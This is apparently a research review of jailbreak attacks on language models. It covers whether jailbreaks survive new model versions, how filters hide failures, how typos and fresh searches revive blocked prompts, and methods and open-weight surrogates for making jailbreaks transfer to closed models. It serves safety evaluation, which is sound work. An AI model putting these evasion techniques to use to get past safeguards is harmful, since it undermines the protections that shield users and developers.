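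After fine-tuning, the branches refused harmful requests at nearly the same rate. Preference optimization, which used examples that rewarded helpfulness, then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points in the branch whose pretraining ended with web text and by 24.0 points in the branch whose pretraining ended with safety text. Two models that share about 99% of their pretraining can therefore look equally safe after one training stage and respond differently to the next. The drop in both branches also shows that preference optimization does not protect a model by itself.

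The order of the text also mattered. Lu and colleagues gave two further branches the same safety text and the same filtered web text in opposite orders. Averaged over three sets of harmful requests, refusal fell by about 21 points when the safety text came last and about 36 when it came first. The effect also appeared outside preference optimization. When they used reinforcement learning to teach the models arithmetic, the web branch lost 16.9 points of refusal and the safety branch lost 6.1, though both learned the task equally well.

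Training on safety text last did not make the model better at recognizing harm. That branch also refused more harmless requests, and a classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two branches' responses were. The experiment used harmful requests without jailbreaks and measured only how often the models refused, so the branches could still have failed on much the same prompts, as twin models do.

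The effect also shrank as more training came before the split. When the final 500 million tokens equaled about 1% of the earlier pretraining, the safety text preserved 9.1 points of refusal on the full set of requests. At 0.1%, it preserved 3.0 points, with wide variation between seeds. After 4 trillion tokens of pretraining, the same amount of safety text preserved only about half a point, so a final stage this short would probably make little difference to a model pretrained on that scale.

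## Whether failures survive into later versions of a model

A developer can give a model a new version number after retraining it from scratch or after changing only a filter on its inputs. Either change could stop prompts that caused failures in the old version from working, but the model itself becomes safer only if its own behaviour has changed.

### What can change between versions

The least disruptive kind of retraining is fresh post-training on the same base model. Old failures should mostly survive this if the developer reuses the safety data, but far fewer should survive if the data changes. A developer can also add safety training to a finished model. *Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2023) tested this on a small scale by fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on about 20,000 public safety examples. Refusals of jailbreaks written by an attacker model rose from about 16% to about 90%,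 but refusals of randomly mutated templates rose only from 14% to 44%. The training also cut the model's accuracy at telling positive from negative reviews from 84% to 52%, which is close to guessing, so some of the new refusals may reflect a general loss of ability.

A new pretraining run changes more, but it seldom reverses a model's response to a prompt. Chang and colleagues compared small models from separate runs with the same data recipe and safety data. Only about two prompts in 1,000 broke one model at least 90% of the time and the other at most 10% of the time, rising to about four in 1,000 when the recipes differed. Most old failures should therefore still occur, but more or less often than before. If nearly all of the tester's prompts stop working at once, new safety data or a new filter is a more likely cause than the pretraining run alone. This assumes that large models behave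 like the small ones in the study.

Some new versions are smaller models distilled from a larger "teacher" model. Meade and colleagues' imitation of Llama2-7B-Chat showed that distillation can copy a model's refusals without copying its resistance to attacks. It is less clear whether the teacher's failures reappear in the copy, because the study tested whether failures found in the copy transferred to the teacher, not the reverse. A small copy might also be unable to follow a complicated prompt that worked on the larger model, so an old failure could disappear without any improvement in safety.

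Finally, the developer can leave the model unchanged and put new filters around it. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) tested a system that compares each prompt with known jailbreaks and then inspects it further before passing it to the model. Of 1,440 jailbreak prompts, 6.9% got past these checks and 4.9% also jailbroke ChatGLM3-6B, the model behind them, so about 71% of the prompts that passed the checks still worked. The filter hid most of the old failures, and anyone who ran the model without it would find them again.

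Filters also hide some kinds of failure better than others. When Chu and colleagues combined eight external defences, attack success averaged over eight models fell to zero for hand-written templates, and from 64% to 19% for an attacker model that revised several prompts at once. If the tester's 100 prompts were all templates, a product with these defences would seem completely repaired.

### Ten releases of GPT models

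Developers of closed models rarely disclose which of these changes they have made, so most studies compare dated releases. Liu and colleagues tested ten releases of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o from June 2023 to November 2024. They took harmful questions from Chu and colleagues' set and used GPT-4 to judge the replies. For each release, they measured how often the model refused unaltered ("clean") queries and prompts from three automated attacks. They ran every test three times, and the table gives the average refusal rates in percent. Higher numbers mean a more resistant model.

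| Release | Clean queries | Mutated templates | Attacker model revising one prompt | Attacker model revising several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 71.3 | 14.4 | 25.0 | 28.7 |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 100.0 | 56.2 | 36.3 | 38.7 |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | 97.5 | 25.0 | 23.1 | 28.7 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 53.7 | 20.6 | 50.0 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 91.2 | 33.8 | 55.0 | 69.4 |
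| GPT-4, January 2024 | 85.0 | 53.7 | 68.1 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4, April 2024 | 69.4 | 13.7 | 63.4 | 71.9 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 53.7 | 21.9 | 10.6 | 21.3 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 68.1 | 45.6 | 21.9 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 71.9 | 55.0 | 22.5 | 35.0 |

Later releases were sometimes less resistant to attacks than earlier ones. GPT-3.5 improved in November 2023 and then lost most or all of the gain in January 2024, depending on the attack. GPT-4 became more resistant through two updates, but its April 2024 release refused only 13.7% of mutated templates, fewer than the original release. That 40-point fall is far larger than the variation between repeated runs.

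GPT-4o improved with every release, but it started far below GPT-4. Its first release refused 10.6% of the prompts that an attacker model had revised one at a time, while the GPT-4 release from a month earlier refused 63.4%. The last GPT-4o release refused 22.5%, so a customer who switched from GPT-4 would have lost much more resistance to this attack than later updates restored.

Liu and colleagues also calculated a relative drop:

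performance drop = (refusal rate on clean queries − refusal rate under attack) ÷ refusal rate on clean queries

This measure can mislead when the clean refusal rate is low. For the attacker model that revised one prompt, the drop was 7% on the June 2023 release of GPT-4 and 20% on the January 2024 release. The older release seems more robust by this measure because its refusal rate was low to begin with and had little room to fall. It refused only half of the attacks, while the newer release refused two-thirds.

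The refusal rates may not show whether old failures survived, because the prompts may have differed between releases. In general, the paper describes using surrogate models to make fixed examples, which were then tried on each version. But for the jailbreaks, it describes an attacking model that uses the target's replies to improve each prompt. If the researchers searched again on every release, the rates measure how easy each release was to break, not whether prompts found on the previous one still worked.

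The other is the judge, which probably counted unhelpful replies as refusals. Among the open models in the same study, the base version of Llama 2-7B scored 99% on clean queries and between 83% and 91% under attack, better than the chat version, which Meta had trained to refuse. A base model often continues the text instead of answering, so its high scores more likely come from unhelpful replies than from refusals.

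This could also have made the November 2023 release of GPT-3.5, which resisted jailbreaks better than the other GPT-3.5 releases, look safer than it was. On ordinary classification tasks it often ignored the required answer format, and it labelled only 19% of review sentences correctly, compared with 87% for the release before it and 74% for the one after. Liu and colleagues suggest that new safety systems made the model worse at ordinary tasks. It may also have followed jailbreaks less often because it was poor at following instructions.

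### Open models across several generations

Released weights let researchers retest old versions of a model exactly as they were. In the smallest Qwen models that Liu and colleagues tested, refusals of unaltered queries rose from 25% in version 1.5 to 91% in version 3. Refusals of an attacker model's prompts hardly changed, at 16% to 18% when the attacker revised one prompt and 18% to 19% when it revised several. A tester who used only unaltered queries would therefore conclude that Qwen had become much safer and miss how little its refusals of automated attacks had changed.

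From version 1.5 to version 2.5, the largest Qwen models became more resistant to one attack and less resistant to others, so averaging the attacks would hide both changes. Refusals of mutated templates rose from 9% to 24%, but refusals of single prompts revised by an attacker model fell from 35% to 15%.

Small differences between versions are also unreliable. Liu and colleagues' figures imply that the success rate of attacks using mutated templates rose from 24% on Llama 2-7B-Chat to 32% on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Chu and colleagues ran the same kind of attack on the same two models, and success fell from 41% to 31%. The two teams disagree about which model is safer against this attack, even though they share several members and used the same questions and judging instructions. A ten-point change between versions is therefore weak evidence until someone replicates it.

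Research on code written by much newer language models shows a similar mixture of gains and losses, though insecure code is only an analogy for jailbreaks. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) studied three successive releases from each of seven model families, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They generated 380,800 programs and tested whether each one worked and resisted a specific attack. In every family, the newest release wrote more code that was both working and secure than the first did. But the newest proprietary models reintroduced some memory and integer errors that earlier releases had avoided. Santos de Moura and colleagues therefore recommend comparing each release with its immediate predecessor, one type of weakness at a time, because an overall improvement can hide the return of an earlier weakness.

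GPT-3.5 refused the two attacker models' prompts at nearly the same rate in its June 2023 and January 2024 releases, but the rate was about ten percentage points higher in the November release between them. Comparing only the first and last of these releases would miss that temporary increase.

### Tests every two weeks

OpenAI pointed the general name "GPT-3.5 Turbo" to the June 2023 release until 16 February 2024 and then to the January 2024 release, so customers who used that name skipped the November release. Chu and colleagues were testing both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks at the time, using only black-box attacks.

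After the switch, success on GPT-3.5 declined for every attack except the attacker model that revised one prompt. Hand-written templates and most attacks that disguise the request, for example by encoding it, largely stopped working. Success rates changed relatively little for the mutation search and both attacker models. This agrees with Liu and colleagues, who compared the same two releases and found little or no change for the attacker models and a moderate improvement for mutated templates.

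GPT-4 stayed on its June 2023 release throughout, and its results were steadier. One hand-written template and one encoding became slightly less successful. Chu and colleagues suspect that small unannounced updates caused these declines and the fluctuations that continued on GPT-3.5 after February. Two or three slight declines among many attacks could also be due to chance.

The uneven declines on GPT-3.5 have two possible explanations. OpenAI could have trained the model or a filter against the templates and standard encodings, which are easier to collect than an attacker model's prompts. The researchers may also have repeated the searches at each test, which would have let the attacker models adapt to the new release while the templates stayed the same. In either case, a tester who had only the old templates would have seen a much larger improvement than one who could search again.

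### Repaired weaknesses and memorized prompts

When an old prompt stops working, the developer may have repaired the underlying weakness, or the model or its filter may only have learned to recognize that prompt. Testing close variants can help distinguish the two, because small changes in wording should bring the failure back if only the original wording was blocked, but not if the weakness is gone.

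*Do Anything Now* (2023), a study of jailbreak prompts shared online, made this comparison on the November 2023 release of GPT-3.5. The researchers took the most effective prompts and added random typos to a small share of the words.

| Words changed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 47.7% |
| 1% | 51.7% |
| 5% | 77.8% |
| 10% | 85.7% |

Adding typing errors to jailbreaks nearly doubled their success rate, although the errors add nothing to the meaning and should have made the jailbreaks slightly less effective. The researchers conclude that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that rewording could evade. Liu and colleagues found this release to be the most resistant of the three GPT-3.5 versions, so part of its apparent resistance may have depended on recognizing familiar text.

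The result fits well with the model having memorized the prompt, but does not prove it. Misspellings might also make harmful intent harder to detect, even in prompts the model has not seen before. Testing the same misspelled prompts on the June 2023 release would help separate the two explanations. If the misspellings raised the success rate there too, they would be helping in some way unrelated to the new safeguard.

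Rewording does not always restore a failure. *GuardrailAgent* used GPT-4o-mini to replace words with synonyms in each of the 1,440 prompts, for up to 20 rounds, to make them look less like known jailbreaks. Of the reworded prompts, 232 got past the first check, which looks for resemblance to known jailbreaks, and 48 of those also got past further inspection. Twenty reworded prompts (1.4%) broke the model, compared with 4.9% of the originals.

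The reworded prompts were also less effective. Of those that passed the checks, 42% broke the model, compared with 71% of the originals that passed. The researchers suggest that the synonyms removed cues that had made the prompts effective. They designed the procedure only to reduce the similarity score, so it could easily produce a prompt that looked new but no longer worked. An attacker who also checked that each prompt still worked would probably do better.

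A tester should therefore try each variant on the old release first and keep only those that still break it. Otherwise, a variant that stopped working because it was reworded will look like evidence that the new release fixed the failure. Trying the remaining variants on the new release and then running a new search gives more informative results.

| Old prompts | Variants that still break the old release | New search | Most likely explanation |
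|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | Work | Succeeds | The developer blocked particular wordings |
| Fail | Fail | Succeeds | The developer repaired one weakness and left others |
| Fail | Fail | Fails | The model is harder to break, or the search was too weak |

Adding a filter and retraining the model can produce the same results in this test. Telling them apart requires access to the model without its filters, which outside testers seldom have.

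### Why a new search can succeed where old prompts fail

Prompts found by a search would succeed less often when retested, even on an unchanged model, because the search keeps any prompt that worked once and some worked by luck. Suppose a tester tries 1,050 candidates on a model, of which 50 always succeed and 1,000 succeed 5% of the time. The first test produces about 100 successes, half of them lucky. If the tester sends those 100 prompts to the same model again, only about 52 will work. If the second test instead used a later release that was just as vulnerable, the fall from 100 to 52 would look like a safety improvement. Retesting the prompts on the old release alongside the new one avoids this error.

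A real fall in success still leaves room for a new search. The 100 prompts are a small sample of a model's failures, and a developer can remove them without removing many others. Suppose each new candidate had a 5% chance of breaking the old release and has a 1% chance of breaking the new one. The new release is five times as resistant to a single candidate, but a search that tries 200 of them will find at least one failure with probability

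1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.87

This assumes independent candidates. A search that learns from the model's replies should do better than one that guesses repeatedly.

Chu and colleagues tested three Llama chat models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and their results show the difference. They used the same hand-written templates on every model but ran the three kinds of search from scratch on each one. The table gives success rates in percent.

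| What the researchers sent | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questions | 31 | 39 | 39 |
| Three hand-written templates, average | 16 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient search for a token string | 56 | 51 | 48 |
| Attacker model revising several prompts | 44 | 47 | 43 |
| Known template plus a searched string | 88 | 88 | 55 |
| Questions translated into Zulu | 8 | 14 | 21 |

The templates had almost completely stopped working by Llama 3, but a search that combined a known template with a new string succeeded as often on Llama 3 as on Llama 2. On Llama 3.1 it still succeeded on more than half of the questions. Replaying only the templates would not have revealed these failures.

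The later models became more resistant in one respect. Attacks raised the success rate by less, because these models already answered more of the plain questions. The gradient search raised success by 25 percentage points on Llama 2 but only 9 on Llama 3.1, and the gain from the combined method fell from 57 points to 16. The fresh searches therefore show a moderate improvement, while the old templates seem to show a complete one.

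Translating questions into Zulu became a more successful attack with each Llama version, possibly because the newer models understand more Zulu, although it never did better than asking plainly in English. An attack can thus fail on one version because the model doesn't understand it and succeed on a later version that does. A tester who discarded every prompt that had failed on the old release would miss the attacks that now work.

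### What a controlled comparison would need

Neither Liu and colleagues nor Chu and colleagues tested a frontier model from 2026. The newest systems in their comparisons are OpenAI's GPT-4o release of November 2024 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 of April 2025. Neither team replayed the exact prompts it had confirmed on one closed release against its successor, with the filters held constant. Their results are good evidence that updates do not always make a model more resistant, but they don't show how many of the tester's 100 prompts would still work on a current system.

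A fixed collection of attacks would be a reasonable starting point for testing whether failures survive into later versions. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied 11 attack methods to 60 harmful questions, producing 660 prompts. Its judge removes material unrelated to the question from each reply and counts the attack as a success only if the rest answers the question completely. On 330 GPT-4o mini replies that contained no stock refusal phrases, the judge's verdicts matched human labels 97.3% of the time. Such a judge should not count long, safe answers from a new version as jailbreaks, though its accuracy would still need checking on each version.

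## Experiments that try to raise transfer

Several teams have modified jailbreak search methods to find prompts that transfer more often. Each change is based on a particular explanation of why prompts fail on other models, so the results also test that explanation.

### How a search overfits its source

The most common explanation for poor transfer is overfitting, where a search lowers the loss by exploiting details that only the source model has. Suppose a search on model A chooses between two prompts, and a model complies whenever its loss on a prompt is below 1.2.

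| | Loss on A | Loss on B | Loss on C | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Candidate 2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A search on model A alone keeps candidate 1, which breaks only A, and discards candidate 2, which would have broken all three models. A search that used the average loss would keep candidate 2 instead.

The loss only roughly predicts whether a string will work, even on the source model. *AmpleGCG* (2024) tracked the candidate strings from a token search against Llama-2-7B-Chat. Strings with lower losses were more likely to work, but some low-loss strings failed and many with higher losses succeeded. When low-loss strings failed, the first token of the desired reply was still unlikely, so the model never began to comply.

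### Telling a stronger attack from better transfer

If a new method doubles the success rate on model B, its prompts may depend less on the details of model A, or they may be stronger against every model. In the invented example below, each method produces 100 prompts, and every prompt that breaks B also breaks A.

| Method | Prompts that break A | Prompts that break B | Carry-over rate |
|---|---|---|---|
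| Original | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Stronger attack | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Better transfer | 50 | 40 | 80% |

An attacker would value both new methods equally, but only the last one supports the claim that the original prompts were too closely fitted to A.

Comparing success on the target with success on the source is a simple way to check. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak research, defines

transfer ratio = success rate on the target ÷ success rate on the source

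In the review's tests, the attack with the highest average success on the targets (43%) had a transfer ratio of only 0.46. The highest ratio, 2.62, came from an attack that succeeded on the targets 11% of the time. A ratio above 1 usually means the source was harder to break than the target, so an attack can have a high ratio because it often fails on its source.

The carry-over rate counts only prompts that worked on the source, but it still depends on which source the search used. *It's a TRAP!* (2025) tested hidden instructions against AI agents that browse the web. Attacks that worked on GPT-5 carried over to other models 82.5% of the time on average, versus 39.1% for attacks that worked on DeepSeek-R1. A fair comparison of two methods therefore has to run both on the same source.

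Even then, the new prompts might break the source every time and the old ones only half the time. If transfer depends on an attack being strong enough to overcome the target's resistance, the new prompts will transfer more often for that reason alone. Comparing prompts of equal strength avoids this problem. Angell and colleagues came close to this when they trained source models to imitate their targets. They counted only prompts whose average StrongREJECT score on the source exceeded a threshold, and the training raised success on the target at every threshold from 0.5 to 0.9. At 0.9, the prompts could differ little in strength, so most of the gain there probably reflects better transfer.

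### Searching against several models

Searching against several models at once rests on the assumption that prompts found using one model fail on others because they exploit the first model's quirks. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024) notes that, in the older literature on predictive models, attacks transferred better when the search used more models and more varied ones.

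The evidence from language models is mixed. Zou and colleagues' pooled strings worked on several commercial models, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that images optimized on eight models broke those eight and no others. Meade and colleagues also got inconsistent transfer from groups of models, but their groups had little variety. The version of their study titled *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) lists five groups, of which four contain two models from a single family and the fifth combines Vicuna and Guanaco, both built on Meta's LLaMA. Their results are therefore weak evidence against searching on a more varied set.

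*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) tested the effect of source-model variety more directly by changing the source models while keeping the search method the same. Adding models with different tokenizers, such as Llama 3, raised the success rate on GPT-4 from 12.2% to 22.0%. The paper concludes that its prompts transfer mainly because the search covers different tokenizers.

The comparison does not fully support that conclusion, because Llama 3 is also harder to break than many open models, and including it may have led the search to stronger prompts. Adding an equally resistant model with a familiar tokenizer would separate the two explanations. The gain is also small in absolute terms. The paper's success rates for its own method are consistent with a test set of 41 requests, which would mean that success on GPT-4 rose from five requests to nine.

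### Relaxing the demand for an exact opening

Gradient searches usually reward a prompt for making the model begin its reply with particular words. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding not Forcing*, argue that this requirement makes prompts specific to the source model, because models differ in how they would naturally begin the same harmful answer. Their version guides how the model begins its reply and allows the later wording to differ.

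They searched on Llama-3-8B and tested the results on seven other models with 200 requests, using HarmBench's classifier as the judge. The table gives average success rates in percent.

| Search objective | Source | Seven targets | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.5 | 18.4 | 0.58 |
| With guidance about the opening | 51.0 | 44.8 | 0.88 |
| With guidance and tolerance for later wording | 85.2 | 50.3 | 0.59 |

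The paper emphasizes the rise from 18.4% to 50.3%, but success on the source rose in the same proportion. The first and last rows alone show an attack that became stronger without transferring any better. The middle row suggests that guidance helped more on the targets than on the source, while tolerance for later wording helped mainly on the source. That row is uncertain, however, because success on the source varied by about 25 points between runs.

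With Llama-2-7B as the source, the full method raised the transfer ratio from 0.40 to 0.64, so the gain did not come only from prompts working better on the source. The improvement also depended heavily on the target. For prompts from Llama 3, success rose from 17.8% to 88.2% on Vicuna but only from 5.8% to 13.5% on GPT-4.

The original strings may have failed on some targets because they made the requests unreadable, rather than because they had overfitted. In the paper's sample replies, GPT-4's reply described the request as unclear because of the jumbled text, and Vicuna's described the text as difficult to understand. In HarmBench's results, plain requests succeeded more often on Vicuna-7B than requests with the original strings did in this study. A method that produces clearer prompts could therefore do better even if the original strings had not overfitted. The guidance might also help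 without any search, but the main comparison does not test guidance alone.

Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, later reran the original and relaxed objectives with the same classifier and with Llama-2-7B as the source. Five of their targets also appear in the earlier study: Qwen2, Vicuna, Yi-1.5, Gemma and GPT-3.5. The table shows success rates in percent, and the target figures are averages over those five models.

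| | Yang and colleagues | Xiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source, original objective | 50.8 | 43.7 |
| Source, relaxed objective | 77.8 | 64.3 |
| Targets, original objective | 26.9 | 49.0 |
| Targets, relaxed objective | 65.4 | 60.3 |

The two teams got similar results on the targets with the relaxed objective but very different results with the original, so the gain was about 38 points in the first study and 11 in the second. In the second study, the transfer ratio for these targets fell from 1.12 to 0.94 because the relaxed objective helped more on the source than on the targets. Yang and colleagues used much longer strings, which may have confused the targets more and made the original objective look unusually poor.

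Changing the objective can also strengthen an attack on one model without making it transfer. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026), a new objective substantially raised an image's success on Qwen2-VL-7B, but the image did not work on other models. The paper attributes this to severe overfitting and adds restrictions on the image to prevent it. It argues that attacks transfer better when they use patterns that many vision-language models have learned to recognize.

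### Changing how a model reads intent

In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) instead suggest that a jailbreak works by drawing the source model's attention away from the words that reveal a harmful purpose, and fails on another model when that model attends to those words.

Lin and colleagues estimated each word's importance by removing it and measuring the change in the model's prediction about the request's intent. In one example, a token string accounted for 63% of the importance on the source model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, but 35% on the 13-billion-parameter version. The share for a readable prompt from an attacker model fell from 67% to 43%. Swapping the two halves of the token string also reduced its share on the source model to 40%. They conclude that such prompts depend on the source model's probability distribution over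 text, which they call "distributional dependency".

The swap shows that the string depends on its exact order, but not that this dependence is specific to one model. The paper's wider comparison doesn't account for the number of tokens. It sums the differences in importance between source and target over all tokens, and the total was about seven times as large for token strings as for the paper's own method. Token strings add many tokens to a request, while the paper's method only replaces existing words, so the strings would have a larger total even if the difference per token were the same.

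The success rates also suggest that overfitting to the source model is not the main obstacle to transfer. Strings found on Llama-2-7B-Chat succeeded on 1.4% of requests to a larger model from the same family, but on 96.1% of requests to a model from Mistral, an unrelated developer. If overfitting were the main obstacle, the strings should have worked better on the larger Llama model. A difference in how well the two target models resist attacks explains the results better, although the judge checked only for refusal phrases and may have exaggerated success on the Mistral model.

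Lin and colleagues' method tries to change how a model reads a request's intent, without aiming for a particular reply. They report success rates between 93.1% and 100% on six targets from the Llama, Vicuna, Mistral and GPT families, again measured by checking replies for refusal phrases. When a success also required GPT-4 to judge the reply harmful, the rate on GPT-4 fell from 97.7% to 63.6%. The rewording could have made some requests vaguer, so that a model answered a milder question without refusing.

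These headline rates do not measure transfer in the strict sense. The method could query the target more than once and needed 2.9 queries on average, and repeated attempts alone raise a success rate.

The experiment also can't show whether the new method's prompts transfer better or are just stronger attacks. The new method used BERT-Large, an older model that fills in missing words, as its source, while the rival methods used Llama-2-7B-Chat, so the comparison changes both the source and the method. BERT does not answer requests, so it has no success rate to compare with the targets'. Lin and colleagues could have run all the methods with Llama-2-7B-Chat as the source and compared prompts that broke it equally often, with one query to each target.

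### Choosing among many candidates

A search may already find prompts that transfer and then discard them, as in the example with two candidates. If so, a better rule for choosing among the candidates would improve transfer even without a new objective.

Xiao and colleagues tested a rule that gives extra weight to the requests on which a candidate string does worst. The rule favours strings that work broadly over those with a good average loss because they do extremely well on easy requests. It uses only the source model. With the original objective, the rule raised success on the source from 43.7% to 78.7%, and average success on seven targets from about 53% to 69%. The transfer ratio fell from 1.21 to 0.87, so this result by itself is evidence of a stronger attack rather than better transfer.

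Their results with the relaxed objective are more informative because they also applied the rule to one stage of the search at a time. The averages in the table are calculated from the paper's results for individual targets and don't always match the averages printed in the paper.

| Where they applied the new rule | Source success, % | Average target success, % |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 64.3 | 58.8 |
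| Choosing which strings to develop further | 76.8 | 58.7 |
| Choosing the final string | 62.8 | 66.0 |
| Both | 82.7 | 73.5 |

Using the rule to decide which strings to develop strengthened the attack on the source model but not on other models. When the rule was used only for the final choice, the success rate on the source barely changed, but the rate on the target rose by seven points. This would be expected if the search had been finding more transferable strings but not selecting them. However, the result comes from only three runs, with a standard deviation of 6 points on the source, and it did not recur with the original objective, where using the rule for the final choice improved both rates.

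Choosing candidates by their success on other models would address the problem more directly, but those models would then be part of the search. If a tester tries 1,000 candidates on B and keeps the 100 that work, their success on B is not evidence of transfer. The tester would need to try them on a third model that was not used to choose them.

The benefit also depends on how much the original search overfits. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) describes how to build safety benchmarks from attacks on several development models. One multi-turn attack worked about as well on the other development models as on the one it was made for. Selecting for transfer would probably add little to such an attack, but a token string fitted to one model has much more room to improve.

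## Open-weight models as surrogates for closed ones

Suppose that model B is a closed commercial system. A gradient-guided search can't run on it, so the tester needs an open-weight surrogate.

Attackers and evaluators use surrogates for much the same reasons. In his seminar talk, Angell said that a closed model limits the kinds of attack a searcher can run, and that its provider may ban the account. Frontier laboratories had emailed jailbreak researchers he knew to ask what they were trying to do. Closed models can also be too expensive to test at scale. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) tried 70 known jailbreaks on 11,279 harmful requests, or about 790,000 replies per model, for 15 open models, and left closed ones out of the main experiments because of the expense. Evaluators also benefit because released weights stay the same, so another team can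 repeat the test.

### What makes a surrogate informative

A surrogate is informative if a prompt's success on it changes the odds that the prompt will work on the target. Angell and colleagues' similarity measure might help testers choose a surrogate, but it requires the internal activations of both models. Testers cannot see a closed target's activations, so they have to rely on indirect signs, such as who developed the model and how it replies.

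Shukla and colleagues' results give less support than one might expect to using a smaller model from the target's own family as a surrogate. Their program learned by trial which of the 70 jailbreaks to prefer on one model, then applied those preferences to another. The table shows success rates on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

| Model on which the program learned its preferences | Success on Gemma 3 27B |
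|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B itself | About 89% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 87% |
| Gemma 3 4B | About 82% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88% |

Llama, from a different company, was as good a guide as the closest Gemma model. Some jailbreaks work on almost any model, so testers can find them with almost any surrogate. The choice of surrogate matters more when the target is unusual. One template succeeded on about 73% of requests on average across the 15 models, but on only 6% with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. When the program learned its preferences on gpt-oss-20b itself, its success rate on that model was 49%. A tester who relied on a more typical surrogate could have concluded that gpt-oss-20b was nearly immune. A closed model with unusual safety training might be another exception, and the tester would have no way to know beforehand.

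The surrogate also has to understand the prompt. A small one would have missed the GPT models' weakness to Zulu translations, for example. If *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* is right about why image attacks seldom transfer, an open model should predict a closed model's failures better on text than on images.

### Training a surrogate to imitate its target

Angell and colleagues tested whether training could improve a poor surrogate. They chose three pairs of models from different families and trained the surrogate in each pair to imitate the target's answers to harmless requests. All the targets were open-weight, which let the researchers measure the similarity between the two models in each pair.

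| Target | Surrogate | Rise in similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.10 to 0.12 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.10 to 0.12 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.14 (from 0.28 to 0.42) |

The surrogates were always smaller than their targets because, as Angell explained, anyone studying a closed frontier model would be in the same position.

The researchers trained the surrogate on the target's answers to 52,000 instructions from Alpaca, the public dataset that also supplied the prompts for the similarity measure. The target received no harmful requests at this stage. Fine-tuning on harmless data tends to weaken a model's refusals, so the researchers added 5,120 refusals that the surrogate had written before training. Without them, Angell said, the training completely broke the surrogate's safety behaviour.

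For the Gemma and Qwen pair, the rise from 0.28 to 0.42 means that the two models shared about 59 of a prompt's 100 nearest neighbours, up from 44. In all three pairs, similarity rose quickly and then levelled off within one pass through the data. The surrogate had probably trained on the prompts used to compare it with the target, so some of the increase might not appear on new prompts.

The researchers first measured transfer on their fixed list of jailbreak prompts. At each stage of training, they reselected the prompts that were strong on the surrogate and averaged the target's best scores on them. This average rose in all three pairs. In the talk, Angell called the gain "a little bit marginal", though it was larger for the largest pair.

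They then searched for new token strings on each surrogate before and after the imitation training. Strings from the trained surrogates transferred better at every threshold. Angell described the improvement as marginal for the smallest pair and a relative increase of almost 50% or more for the larger ones. With only three pairs, the trend could come from the particular models rather than their size. Many searches failed on the surrogate, and the comparison excludes them.

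### Does similarity cause the gain?

The first version of the paper concludes that the added similarity "causally improves" transfer. The abstract of the ICLR version, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, says that imitation training "systematically increases" transfer and presents this as evidence beyond correlation. It also adds the contrast between personas and ciphers, which is not a control for the training experiment.

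The experiment is stronger evidence than the correlation across 20 models. Each target stayed the same, so its general weakness can't explain why transfer to it rose. But the training also changed things about the surrogate other than its similarity to the target.

It also changed which prompts the researchers counted. An invented example shows how this could raise the transfer score by itself.

| | Before training | After training |
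|---|---|---|
| Prompts that break the surrogate | 100 | 70 |
| Of these, prompts that also break the target | 40 | 40 |
| Carry-over rate | 40% | 57% |

In this example, the surrogate has lost 30 weaknesses that the target never had. This raises carry-over, even though the surrogate shares no more of the target's weaknesses than before and the tester has found no new failure in the target.

Something similar happened with one well-known role-play template. Qwen 2.5 7B averaged nearly 0.9 on it, while Llama 3.1 8B was much more resistant. After learning to imitate Llama's harmless answers, Qwen became far more resistant too. This template showed an especially large gap between models, and Angell warned against drawing "wild conclusions" from it. A surrogate that raises fewer false alarms would be useful to an evaluator, but that is different from inheriting the target's vulnerabilities, which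 is how the paper describes the change.

Fine-tuning might also change a model's weaknesses no matter which model wrote the training answers. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* trained three open models on refusals from o1-mini, a closed OpenAI model, to about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in several languages. All three became easier to jailbreak, by up to 16.6 percentage points. This doesn't conflict with the result from Angell and colleagues, who used harmless answers, but it shows that training on a closed model's refusals doesn't necessarily reproduce its resistance to jailbreaks.

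At the seminar, a listener asked whether Qwen's resistance came from Llama or from the fine-tuning process. Angell replied that they might not have enough evidence to distinguish the two. A useful control would be to train the same surrogate, with the same added refusals, on a third model's answers. If its failures transferred to the original target just as well, that target's answers would not explain the gain in transfer.

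The researchers ran a control within the Llama family, where training a 3-billion-parameter model on an 8-billion-parameter model's answers left their similarity almost unchanged, so imitation training doesn't always raise similarity. Measuring transfer between these models would be a good further test, because if transfer rose while similarity stayed flat, something other than similarity would have to be the cause.

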